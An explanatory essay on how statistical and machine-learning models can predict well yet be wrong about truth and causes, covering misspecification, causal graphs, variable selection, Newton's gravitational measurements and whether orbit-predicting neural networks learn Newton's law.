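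| Line | If the truth is y = x² | If the truth is y = x³ | Expected truthlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x − 1/8 | 0.889 | 0.794 | 0.860 |
| y = x − 1/6 | 0.857 | 0.821 | 0.846 |

She should choose y = x − 1/8. Niiniluoto's answer can differ from Vassend's because it depends on how much closer one hypothesis would be, as well as on the probability that it is closer. If the probabilities of the two truths were 0.48 and 0.52, y = x − 1/6 would be more likely to be the closer line, but y = x − 1/8 would still have the higher expected truthlikeness.

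Vassend concedes that this approach may avoid the conflict with the likelihood, but objects that scientists can rarely apply it. The builder would need a probability for every possible relationship between pressure and wind speed, and nobody has a list. Even in simple languages, the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. With two yes-or-no properties, such as being a swan and being white, there are four kinds of thing. There are 15 possible complete descriptions of which kinds exist, since at least one kind must exist. With five properties, there are about 4.3 billion such descriptions.

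The objection is strong but not decisive. Statisticians can spread probability over very flexible families of curves and use a computer to average over them without listing each one. The answer will be useful if the family contains a curve near the truth, which is a much weaker assumption than that some straight line is true. But researchers still have to decide what the family contains and how to spread the probability, and when data are scarce these choices can determine the result.

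### How often does the worse hypothesis win?

In *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019) defined an error as choosing the hypothesis further from the truth in KL divergence. They used simulations and approximate formulas based on the normal distribution to study how often different methods make this error when both candidates are false.

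In one example, the true chance of success on each observation is 0.65, and the researcher compares two false values, 0.75 and 0.5. The better candidate is 0.75, because its KL divergence from the truth is smaller by 0.021 per observation. Dennis and colleagues compared two methods.

The first is the standard *Neyman-Pearson test*. The researcher treats 0.75 as the null hypothesis and rejects it in favour of 0.5 when the number of successes is so low that it would occur in only 5% of samples if 0.75 were true.

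The other method follows the statistician Richard Royall. The researcher calculates the ratio of the two likelihoods and compares it with a fixed threshold, such as 8. A ratio above 8 is strong evidence for one hypothesis, a ratio below 1/8 is strong evidence for the other, and anything in between is weak evidence. The probabilities below come from their formulas with a threshold of 8.

| Observations | Test rejects 0.75 in favour of 0.5 | Ratio strongly favours 0.5 | Ratio gives weak evidence |
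|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.997 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | above 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The test's error rate, nominally 5%, approaches 100% as data accumulate. With 100 observations, the test rejects 0.75 if fewer than about 68% are successes. With 1,000, the cut-off is about 73%, so a sample with 65% successes falls well below it. The likelihood ratio favours 0.75 whenever more than 63.1% of the observations are successes, whatever the sample size. The probability of strongly misleading evidence rises at first, reaching about 21% at 100 observations, because small samples usually give only weak evidence. It then falls towards zero.

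The test correctly rejects 0.75, which is false, but adopting 0.5 instead is a mistake. The result also depends on which value the researcher makes the null hypothesis, since a test of 0.5 against 0.75 would almost always reject 0.5 in favor of 0.75 given enough observations. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the problem disappears in this case if the researcher compares "at least 0.75" with "below 0.75", because one of these must be true if the observations are independent and have the same chance of success.

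The likelihood ratio succeeds here because the definition of an error uses KL divergence, which the ratio estimates. If the true chance were 0.628, 0.75 would be closer to it than 0.5 by simple subtraction, but the ratio would eventually favour 0.5. Subhash Lele, one of the authors, had allowed for this in 2004. He defined an *evidence function* as an estimate from data of how much closer one model is to the truth than another, by whatever measure the researcher chooses. His proposal resembles Vassend's, but it also requires the chances of weak and misleading evidence to approach zero as data accumulate.

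Dennis and colleagues find that differences in BIC are evidence functions by this standard, but differences in AIC are not. As with the idle parameter, AIC's chance of favouring a needlessly large model does not shrink as data accumulate, while BIC's falls to zero.

This difference remains when both models are false. If the same hypothesis is the closest to the truth in each model, the error rates under AIC still settle at fixed values, which now depend on the true distribution, while those under BIC still fall to zero. If the closest hypotheses differ, the error rates fall to zero under both criteria. Vassend cites AIC as a measure of evidence that is consistent with KL divergence, but this holds only if we judge each model by its closest member. If we judge models by their predictive accuracy after fitting, the smaller of two models with the same closest member is closer to the truth, yet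 AIC continues to prefer the larger one in some samples.

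## Can a model predict well and be wrong about causes?

The false hypotheses in the last section all gave at least slightly wrong probabilities. But a model can give exactly the right probabilities and still mislead anyone who reads it as an account of causes.

Suppose that rainfall X raises the level of a river Y, and that the river's level determines the reading Z on a gauge:

Y = X + noise of variance 1,
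Z = Y + noise of variance 0.1.

X has mean 0 and variance 1, and all distributions are normal. A researcher wants to predict the river's level from the other two quantities.

| Predictors | Best equation | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Y = X | 1 |
| Gauge | Y = 0.952Z | 0.095 |
| Both | Y = 0.091X + 0.909Z | 0.091 |

The gauge predicts the river's level far better than rainfall does, although it has no influence on the river. Its error variance is 0.1, compared with 1 for rainfall, so the best equation combining the two gives the gauge ten times the weight. Rainfall gets a coefficient of 0.091, although one more unit of rain raises the river by 1. If someone moved the gauge's needle up by one unit, the equation would predict a rise of 0.909, but the river would not change. If someone set the needle at random every day, with its usual spread, the equation's error variance would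 rise from 0.091 to 3.56, while that of the rainfall equation would still be 1.

The equation is correct about days that nobody has interfered with. Among days with the same gauge reading, an extra unit of rain goes with a level that is 0.091 higher on average. The regression contains the true distribution of Y given X and Z, so as data accumulate, its KL divergence shrinks to zero and its coefficients converge to 0.091 and 0.909. No mistake shows up in Shmueli's division of prediction error into noise, bias and variance, because the coefficients are good estimates of associations. For Shmueli, an explanatory model should represent a causal function, while a predictive model only has to capture an association.

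Selection criteria make the problem worse. AIC and BIC both favour including the gauge after a handful of observations. With 50 days of data, a researcher using BIC would drop rainfall, the only cause in the list, in about two-thirds of samples.

### Graphs that fit equally well

The researcher might instead fit a *causal graph*, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Three such graphs fit the river data perfectly.

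| Graph | Equations, with noise variances in brackets | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 | Effect on Y of raising Z by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y = X (1); Z = Y (0.1) | 1 | 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | Y = 0.952Z (0.095); X = 0.5Y (0.5) | 0 | 0.952 |
| X ← Y → Z | X = 0.5Y (0.5); Z = Y (0.1) | 0 | 0 |

All three imply that X and Z are independent once we know Y, and no other independence. They produce the same joint distribution from the same number of parameters, so they have the same likelihood, AIC and BIC at every sample size. Graphs that imply the same independences are called *Markov equivalent*. Data of this kind can still rule out some graphs. If rain and the gauge were separate causes of the river's level (X → Y ← Z), they would be uncorrelated, but their correlation here is 0.69.

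Experiments can distinguish causal graphs that predict equally well. If researchers could set the rainfall at random, the river would respond only under the first graph, and setting the gauge would distinguish the other two. Background knowledge is often enough to tell them apart with less effort, since rain falls before the river rises. The shape of the noise can also help, because when relations are linear and the noise is not normal, usually only one direction leaves errors that are independent of the supposed cause.

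Observing a system under changed conditions can partly substitute for an experiment. Suppose that in a wet season the variance of rainfall rises to 4. The slope for predicting the river from the rain stays at 1, but the slope for predicting the rain from the river goes from 0.5 to 0.8. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) describes a body of work that uses such stability, or *invariance*, to look for causes. But an equation can be invariant without being causal. The equation with both rainfall and the gauge also stays the same in the wet season, because the season alters only the rain. Its coefficients would change if the gauge wore out, and with a gauge noise of 1 both would become 0.5. How much invariance reveals about causes therefore depends on which changes researchers happen to have observed.

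### Converging on the right graph

Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, assume only that observations are independent draws from one distribution and that every variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes (the *Markov condition*). Under these assumptions, no method finds the right graph up to Markov equivalence for every possible network, even with unlimited data.

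To see why, suppose a drug X raises blood pressure Y by 1 unit directly, and also releases a hormone W that lowers it by 1:

W = X + u,
Y = X − W + e.

The two effects cancel, leaving Y = e − u, so the dose and the blood pressure are independent. The true graph has three arrows, but a graph with two, X → W ← Y, fits the same distribution exactly, and in it the drug has no effect on blood pressure. Because the data are the same whichever graph is true, a method that finds the true graph in one case must miss it in the other.

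Most researchers respond by assuming *Faithfulness*, the condition that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from cancellation. They defend it by pointing out that exact cancellations take up zero volume among the possible coefficients. Lin and Zhang reply that infinitely many other assumptions also fail only on a set of zero volume, so this can't be a reason for choosing Faithfulness in particular.

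Their own argument follows Lin's strategy for single parameters, which is to look for the highest standard that some method can meet. They require a method to converge on the truth in *almost all* networks of each kind, meaning that every neighbourhood of networks contains a patch free of exceptions. They also require *local uniformity*, meaning that wherever the method converges, the chance of error must fall to zero at a common rate for all sufficiently similar networks with an equivalent graph. They prove that some method meets both requirements if each variable takes finitely many values, and that any method meeting both must fail in worlds like the one with the cancelling drug.

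The proof is short enough to follow in the example.

1. Suppose a method does converge on the three-arrow graph in the cancelling world. By local uniformity, it also converges on that graph in every three-arrow world with nearly the same probabilities.
2. The two-arrow graph fits the same distribution. Since the method must succeed in almost all two-arrow worlds, there is one very close by in which it converges on two arrows.
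3. Some three-arrow world with cancelling effects has exactly the same distribution as that two-arrow world. The method sees the same data there, so it settles on two arrows and is wrong, which contradicts step 1.

A method must therefore give up any network that breaks Judea Pearl's *Minimality* condition. A graph breaks this condition when another graph that also fits the distribution implies all the same independences and at least one more. This gives a reason to prefer the two-arrow graph without assuming that nature is simple.

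The theorem doesn't distinguish between equivalent graphs, so it can't help with the river. "Almost all" is also a geometrical notion and doesn't measure how often cancellation occurs. A thermostat, for example, is built to cancel the effect of the weather on a room's temperature. Near-cancellation also makes effects hard to detect. If the drug's direct effect were 1.01, its net effect would be 0.01, and a researcher would need about 157,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Lin and Zhang note that even under Faithfulness, no sample size is large enough for every network.

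### Choosing variables to estimate an effect

Researchers who want to know the effect of one variable on another usually fit a regression rather than search for a whole graph, and they have to decide which other variables to include. The usual advice is to include *confounders*, which influence both the supposed cause and the outcome, and to leave out *mediators*, through which the cause works. In the river example, rainfall has a total effect of 1 on the gauge, but its coefficient falls to 0 if the regression also includes the river's level. Including a *collider*, which two other variables both influence, can create an association between those two variables where none exists.

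None of this affects how well a variable predicts, so a procedure that selects for prediction may include the wrong variables. Barcellini, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Using causal frameworks to reduce bias in observational TB research*, used three models to estimate how far HIV lowers the chance of successful treatment in 2,220 patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis, 262 of whom had HIV. In one model, they adjusted for confounders identified from a causal diagram. In the other two, they adjusted for variables selected from the data, one by statistical significance and the other by how much each variable changed the estimate for HIV.

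| How variables were chosen | Adjusted success rate with HIV | Adjusted success rate without HIV | Published relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagram | 71% | 79% | 0.69 (0.41–0.98) |
| Statistical significance | 73% | 78% | 0.78 (0.50–1.06) |
| Change in estimate | 74% | 78% | 0.80 (0.51–1.09) |

Both data-driven models included low body weight, which HIV can cause, and extensive lung disease, which Barcellini and colleagues treat as a collider. The models also left out some confounders. The estimated effect of HIV was smaller in both, as expected if the regression had blocked part of the path from HIV to treatment failure.

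The published ratios are much closer to odds ratios, which would be 0.65, 0.76 and 0.80, than to ratios of success rates. A success rate of 71% against 79% is a ratio of 0.90, so under the causal model the reduction in the chance of success is nearer to 10% than to the reported 31%. The three intervals also overlap almost entirely, and the true effect is unknown. The study shows that the choice of variables changes the estimate, but the claim that the causal model is closer to the truth depends on the diagram. Barcellini and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the diagram are debatable, since poor diet could cause low weight and anaemia independently of HIV. When they adjusted for both low weight and anaemia, the ratio was 0.73, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.13.

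Simulations avoid this difficulty because the researcher knows the truth. *Evaluating variable selection strategies for external control arm studies* (2026) covers trials that compare treated patients with patients from outside the trial. Two procedures that choose variables for their predictive value often included either colliders or variables that affect only who gets the treatment. The resulting estimates had biases of −0.243 and −0.275. Adjusting for variables chosen from the causal graph gave more accurate estimates.

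Jahner, Buerkle and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Predictive Models Based on High‐Dimensional Data in Ecology and Evolution*, tested nine methods on simulated data in which exactly 10 variables affected the outcome. They left out confounding to give the methods the best possible chance. One data set had 150 observations and 10,000 variables, and a model given the 10 causal variables could explain 83% of the variance. The counts below are calculated from the error rates they report for three of the methods.

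| Method | True causes found, out of 10 | False causes listed | Variance explained in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero | 9 | about 30 | 75% |
| Bayesian sparse linear mixed model | 6 | about 350 | 62% |
| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | 10 | about 8,800 | 33% |

LASSO predicted nearly as well as possible, although its list had three false causes for every true one. Ranking by accuracy was still useful, since the most accurate of the three methods also listed by far the fewest false causes. Across all the simulations, though, some models with poor lists predicted as well as possible.

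Predictive accuracy can mislead even when the choice of variables isn't in question. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* simulates a treatment that lowers mortality mainly among the sickest patients. In that simulation, a random forest predicted deaths better than a linear model but gave worse estimates of the treatment's effect on each patient. Each estimate depends on the difference between the predictions with and without treatment, so a small error in predicting deaths can be a large error in the estimated effect.

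Following the causal graph isn't always the best way to estimate an effect, however. *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models* (2025) points out that leaving out a confounder can reduce the total error in small samples. Suppose a treatment has an effect of 1 and a confounder has an effect of 0.2. The treatment has a variance of 1.1, of which only 0.1 is independent of the confounder. With 100 patients and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error is 0.10 if we adjust for the confounder and 0.042 if we ignore it. With 400 patients, adjusting is better, with an error of 0.025 compared with 0.035. Ignoring the confounder adds bias but reduces variance, which is the same trade-off that arises in prediction.

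### Do causes predict better in new places?

Models restricted to causes can be less accurate than models that use every available variable, even when conditions change. One might expect the opposite, since rain will go on filling rivers even if a gauge breaks. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared the two kinds of model on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they trained models in some domains and tested them in another. The models that used every variable were more accurate on every task, in the new domain as well as the old. The causal models' accuracy also dropped by no less between domains. Algorithms that search for causes selected variables that predicted no better than the ones Nastl and Hardt chose themselves.

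*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes what Nastl and Hardt's results show. Several of the variables they classed as causes had an unstable relationship with the outcome, and some of the variables they didn't class as causes had a stable one. On this reading, the tasks didn't meet the conditions under which causes should predict better.

Zuo and Wang explain how a model can predict well and be wrong about causes. In their example, Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, but nobody has measured C₁. The available variables are C₂ and X, where X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, and every variance is 1. X doesn't affect Y, but it carries information about C₁. A model fitted under the original conditions has the following error variances and mean squared errors.

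| Conditions | Using the cause C₂ only | Using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in X, standard deviation 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in X, standard deviation 4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

X improves predictions most when the missing cause changes, and worsens them only when X becomes much less reliable. But the model that uses X gives C₂ a coefficient of 1.5, when the true effect is 1. Zuo and Wang propose a method for deciding whether to rely on X in a new setting, based on the variables observed there before any outcomes are known. It did better than fixed choices in simulations and in two applications, although the gain was small in one of them. They also prove that the method can't always work, because a change in the missing cause and a change in X can look identical in the available data.

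Researchers can't infer from a model's success in a new setting that it contains the right causes. A model with only genuine causes may also fail there because it leaves out others.

### Agreeing measurements

Forster and Sober extended Akaike's framework to causal models in their 1994 paper. Each additional cause brings at least one adjustable parameter, so including it improves the AIC score only if the better fit outweighs the penalty. This is a sensible guard against adding causes too freely, but it treats a cause as one more term that may improve predictions. By that test, the gauge belongs in the equation for the river, and the three equivalent graphs are equally good.

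The philosopher William Harper thinks that scientists want more from a theory than accurate prediction, and that Newton's argument for gravity shows what else they want. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, compare two models of the six planets known to Newton. One is Kepler's law, which makes a planet's period T proportional to its distance R from the sun raised to the power 3/2. The other is a quartic, a polynomial in R with powers up to the fourth, fitted by least squares. The quartic comes within 0.002 years of every period, whereas Kepler's law misses Saturn's by about 0.12 years. If the only new data were further measurements of these six planets, the quartic would predict them better. But it gives Uranus, discovered in 1781, a period of about 170 years, and the true figure is 84.

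Akaike's theorem concerns repetitions of the same experiment, so it doesn't protect against choosing a model that predicts well but is wrong about causes. Myrvold and Harper argue that Newton's theory does, because it lets us use each orbit to measure a cause. A planet's acceleration towards the sun is 4π²R/T², where R is its mean distance from the sun and T is the time it takes to complete an orbit. If the sun's pull falls off as the square of the distance, we can multiply any planet's acceleration by (R/d)² to find what the acceleration would be at distance d. Myrvold and Harper do this for a distance of 7 astronomical units, where one unit is the Earth's distance from the sun.

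| Planet | Acceleration at 7 units, in astronomical units per year² |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.8060 |
| Venus | 0.8055 |
| Earth | 0.8057 |
| Mars | 0.8060 |
| Jupiter | 0.8069 |
| Saturn | 0.8120 |

Six separate orbits give the same answer to within 1%. How far an orbit's long axis turns gives a separate measure of how the pull varies with distance. Newton proved that if the axis turns by p degrees per revolution, the force varies as R to the power (360/(360 + p))² − 3. The planets' axes hardly turn, and p = 0 gives exactly −2, while p = 1 would give −2.006. The moon provides a similar check on the Earth's gravity. It is 60 Earth radii away and accelerates towards us at about 0.0027 metres per second². Multiplying that by 60² gives the 9.8 that pendulums measure on the ground. Harper calls this kind of agreement a richer ideal of empirical success than accurate prediction. The coefficients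 of the quartic don't stand for anything that another phenomenon could measure.

A defender of Forster and Sober can account for some of this. A theory with one constant for the sun's pull has five fewer parameters than a theory with a separate constant for each of the six planets, so its AIC penalty is 10 units lower. In *Discussion*, a reply to Myrvold's later work on unified theories, Forster argues that predictive accuracy is the best way to understand the virtue of unification. But the 10-unit difference decides the comparison only while the measurements are rough. Modern astronomers can easily detect the 0.8% by which Saturn's figure exceeds the Earth's, so AIC would now favour six constants for predicting the same planets. Followers of Newton kept the single constant and looked for other causes of the discrepancies. Myrvold and Harper cite the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who in the late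 nineteenth century based his planetary tables on one consistent set of masses for the interacting bodies.

Harper's argument has a weak point, which the philosopher Howard Stein raised at one of his lectures. Each planet stays within a narrow band of distances from the sun. If the sun's pull followed the inverse square in those six bands but behaved very differently between them, all six measurements would still agree. Myrvold and Harper answer that accepting such a rival means losing Newton's measurements without gaining equally rich ones. They add that scientists could dismiss it even before 1759, when Halley's comet, whose orbit runs from 0.6 to about 35 astronomical units, returned as Alexis Clairaut had predicted.

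This is a good reason for preferring Newton's theory, but it depends on assuming that the pull forms a single field with one law at all distances, which the rival contradicts. Agreement makes that assumption more credible, because we wouldn't expect six unrelated pulls to match. But it can't exclude a rival designed to match every observation made so far.

Lin analyses a similar case, Jean Perrin's evidence for atoms. Perrin estimated the number of molecules in a fixed amount of gas from the jittering of particles in a fluid, and again from how particles thin out with height. Atomic theory implies that the two numbers are equal. But they could also be equal by coincidence in a world without atoms, and no measurement of the two numbers would distinguish that world from ours. Lin recommends accepting atoms for as long as the numbers agree, because this goes wrong only if there are no atoms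 and the numbers are exactly equal by coincidence. Such cases form a line in the plane of possible pairs of numbers. He and Zhang reason the same way about the cancelling drug, and the argument has the same gap, because a line can be a tiny part of the plane without being improbable.

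## Do accurate machine-learning models contain the true laws?

The quartic that Myrvold and Harper fitted to Newton's six planets has five coefficients, and that was enough to match the planets' periods without any physics. Neural networks, the main tool of modern machine learning, have millions or billions of coefficients, called *weights*. Some of them predict orbits or the weather extremely well, and scientists would like to know whether they do so by means of the laws that govern these things. (Engineers call a network with its weights already set a "model", although it is a single hypothesis, like one particular parabola.)

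### What a test score measures

Engineers seldom judge a network by AIC. They train it on a random part of the data and score its predictions on the *held-out* rest, which doesn't require counting parameters. The score is also precise. If a network classifies 95% of 10,000 held-out images correctly, the standard error of that score is about 0.2 percentage points.

But like predictive accuracy, the score concerns only data from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a guarantee about average performance on such data.

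Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give an example in which even perfect predictions would not show which law is true. A body is pulled towards a fixed centre. Under one law the pull falls off as the square of the distance, and under the other it grows in proportion to the distance. Both laws give an acceleration of 1 at radius 1, so a body circling at that radius with speed 1 has the same position at every moment under either law. Recordings of this orbit, however many, would therefore not favour one law over the other.

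We can distinguish the two laws with a different experiment, by releasing the body from rest at radius 2. Its initial acceleration is then 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the other, and after 0.4 units of time the two predicted positions are 0.138 apart. If each position reading has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1, we would identify the right law about 75% of the time from one release and about 98.5% of the time from ten.

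### Why counting parameters stops working

Many neural networks with more weights than training examples predict well, although by AIC's reasoning they should predict terribly because they can fit every example exactly, including the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of adjustable coefficients. As the number grew, the error on new images first fell and then rose, as the bias-variance trade-off predicts. The error peaked at 10,000 coefficients, just enough to fit every image, where the predictions were useless. With more coefficients, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest error of the smaller networks. This pattern is known as *double descent*.

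The peak also appears in ordinary regression. Suppose a researcher regresses 100 measurements of y on p inputs unrelated to y. The inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1, and y is pure noise with variance 1, so any relationship the regression fits is overfitting. With more than 100 inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and we choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. On average, overfitting adds p/(99 − p) to the squared prediction error when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101. The last column gives the average AIC score, treating the noise variance as known and leaving out constants.

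| Inputs | Error added by overfitting | Average AIC score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 110 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 150 |
| 98 | 98 | 198 |
| 102 | 100 | 204 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 20,000 |

AIC ranks the regression with 10,000 inputs last, although it overfits least. With about 100 inputs, the regression needs enormous coefficients to pass through every point. With 10,000, it can do so with many small coefficients, whose effects on a new observation mostly average out.

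Averaging out would weaken real effects too. With 1,000 inputs like these, the regression would recover only a tenth of a true effect on average. Very large models therefore predict well only when the training method selects the right kind of solution. Belkin and colleagues suggest that for images and many other data the right kind is a smooth function, and that a larger family of functions contains smoother ones that fit.

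Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that double descent comes from miscounting parameters and doesn't contradict the older theory. However many inputs a regression has, 100 measurements determine at most 100 combinations of coefficients. When they counted the effective parameters that a method uses on new examples, the double-descent curves for regression and decision trees each became a single U. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, extends the point to large networks. One way to count effective parameters is to add up λ/(λ + α) over the directions in which the weights can change, where λ is how sharply the training error curves upwards in that direction and α is a constant. With α = 1, three directions with λ at 100, 10 and 0.01 count as about 1.9 parameters. In an image-recognition network, Wilson found that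 this count rises until the network fits the data almost perfectly and then falls, along with the test error.

The bias-variance decomposition still holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak largely to the variance, which need not keep growing as a model gets larger. Engineers may never see the peak in practice, because they commonly stop training early, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the peak isn't expected to appear when they do.

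### Equal scores, different networks

When many settings of a model's weights fit the training data perfectly, the training method determines which one the model uses. Suppose that y always equals an input x₁, and that a second input x₂ always equals x₁ in the training and held-out data. The rules y = x₁, y = x₂ and y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ all predict the held-out data perfectly. A training method that favors small coefficients selects the third. If the instrument that records x₂ then breaks and gives random readings with the same variance of 1, the mean squared errors of the three rules become 0, 2 and 0.5.

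D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many networks with similar held-out scores. They contrast this with a problem in the data. For example, some networks for diagnosing skin cancer rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles. Because the marks help predict the diagnosis, the highest-scoring network on such data has to use them, and every well-trained network will share this fault. When a procedure is underspecified, networks with similar scores have different faults, and one of them may have no fault.

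Researchers tested whether equally accurate networks behave alike by training networks repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random numbers that set the starting weights. They then ran *stress tests*, which measure performance on, for example, particular groups of people or altered images. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, networks with equivalent scores on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests. The held-out scores therefore cannot show which of these networks is sound, if any is.

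Statisticians call a set of almost equally accurate models a *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one crime. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks within such sets and reports that some with nearly identical accuracy relied on different input features. Even networks whose predictions agreed did not always rely on the same features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network therefore describes one arbitrary member of the set, and another training run might have produced a member that works differently.

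### A network trained on planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits contains Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary motion, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each next position.

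The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in held-out data (R² > 0.9999). One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues investigated what these predictions rested on by studying how the network extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. They used *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train a network's weights on new data. Under Newton's mechanics, an orbit's future depends on a *state* made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network works with this state, it should treat orbits in similar states alike after fine-tuning on a simple function of the state. The researchers fine-tuned it separately on 100 small data sets of this kind. It often gave similar answers for very different states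 and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions at the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they had the network predict only the strength of the force. They then applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, and r is the distance between them.

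| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true state to a simple method that predicts the force at a point from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the search could find the law.

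A small planet's orbit does not depend on the planet's mass, so nobody could work out the full force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance r changes within an orbit, so the network only had to get the force's dependence on r right. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and got the force law m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

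Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network can predict so well without representing the state. They trained networks on lists of moves, and nearly every next move the networks predicted was legal. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, many of its boards had errors, but the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had been trained only to predict the next move, and a rough idea of the board was enough for that. Training on moves still helped a transformer learn to tell which colour had more pieces, which it did with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

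### Was the physics there before fine-tuning?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argue that its test was flawed, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights and may destroy what it is meant to reveal. They left the network unchanged and trained a *linear probe*, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity.

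| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the positions alone | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

All the fine-tuning examples had a star of the same mass, although the original training data covered a wide range of masses. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning on these examples weakened the network's internal representation of speed and distance but left its representation of mass intact. A network that no longer represents distance cannot produce an inverse-square law.

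Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted poorly, and a linear probe for the energy had an average error of 140%. After fine-tuning, the error fell to 18% because the networks had learned the energy from the new examples.

This is a strong objection to the test, but it does not show that the network contained Newton's law. A body's acceleration is roughly its next position minus twice its present one plus its previous one, divided by the square of the time step. Any network that predicts the next position accurately should therefore contain something close to the acceleration, however it makes the prediction. The formula Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe has a 1/r² term but adds a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the mass multiplies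 1/r². Vafa and colleagues had also pointed out that a probe cannot show whether the network uses the quantity the probe reads.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network did not learn the law and ask what prevented it. One cause was that Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used the plain coordinates instead and added a little noise to the past positions during training, which made the predictions more accurate.

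The network still did not use forces until the researchers also limited how many past positions it received. Newton's law determines a planet's next position from its last two, so they compared a network given two positions with one given 100. The table gives the R² of a linear probe for each quantity.

| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
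| Prediction error | higher | lower |

With a long record, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues it. This works better than computing forces, because an average over 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than two positions are. So an engineer who chose between the two networks by their test scores would reject the one that computes forces. A single planet does follow an ellipse, but of the two, only the force law helps predict what happens when a second star passes by.

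Liu and colleagues restricted the network to two positions because they already knew the law's form. Other successes have relied on similar help. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network trained on 30 years of data about the sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression on the network then produced Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also recovered the bodies' masses. Vafa and colleagues note that this network had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it only had to find the force.

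Instead of building in knowledge, researchers can collect different data. Yuan and Liu prove that, under mild conditions, a learner can recover the true law to any accuracy if and only if some permitted experiment can distinguish any two candidate laws. The experimental budget needed rises steeply with accuracy. For example, if the state and controls together have four dimensions, and the learner can only set a starting state and observe later ones, halving the squared error takes about 16 times the budget.

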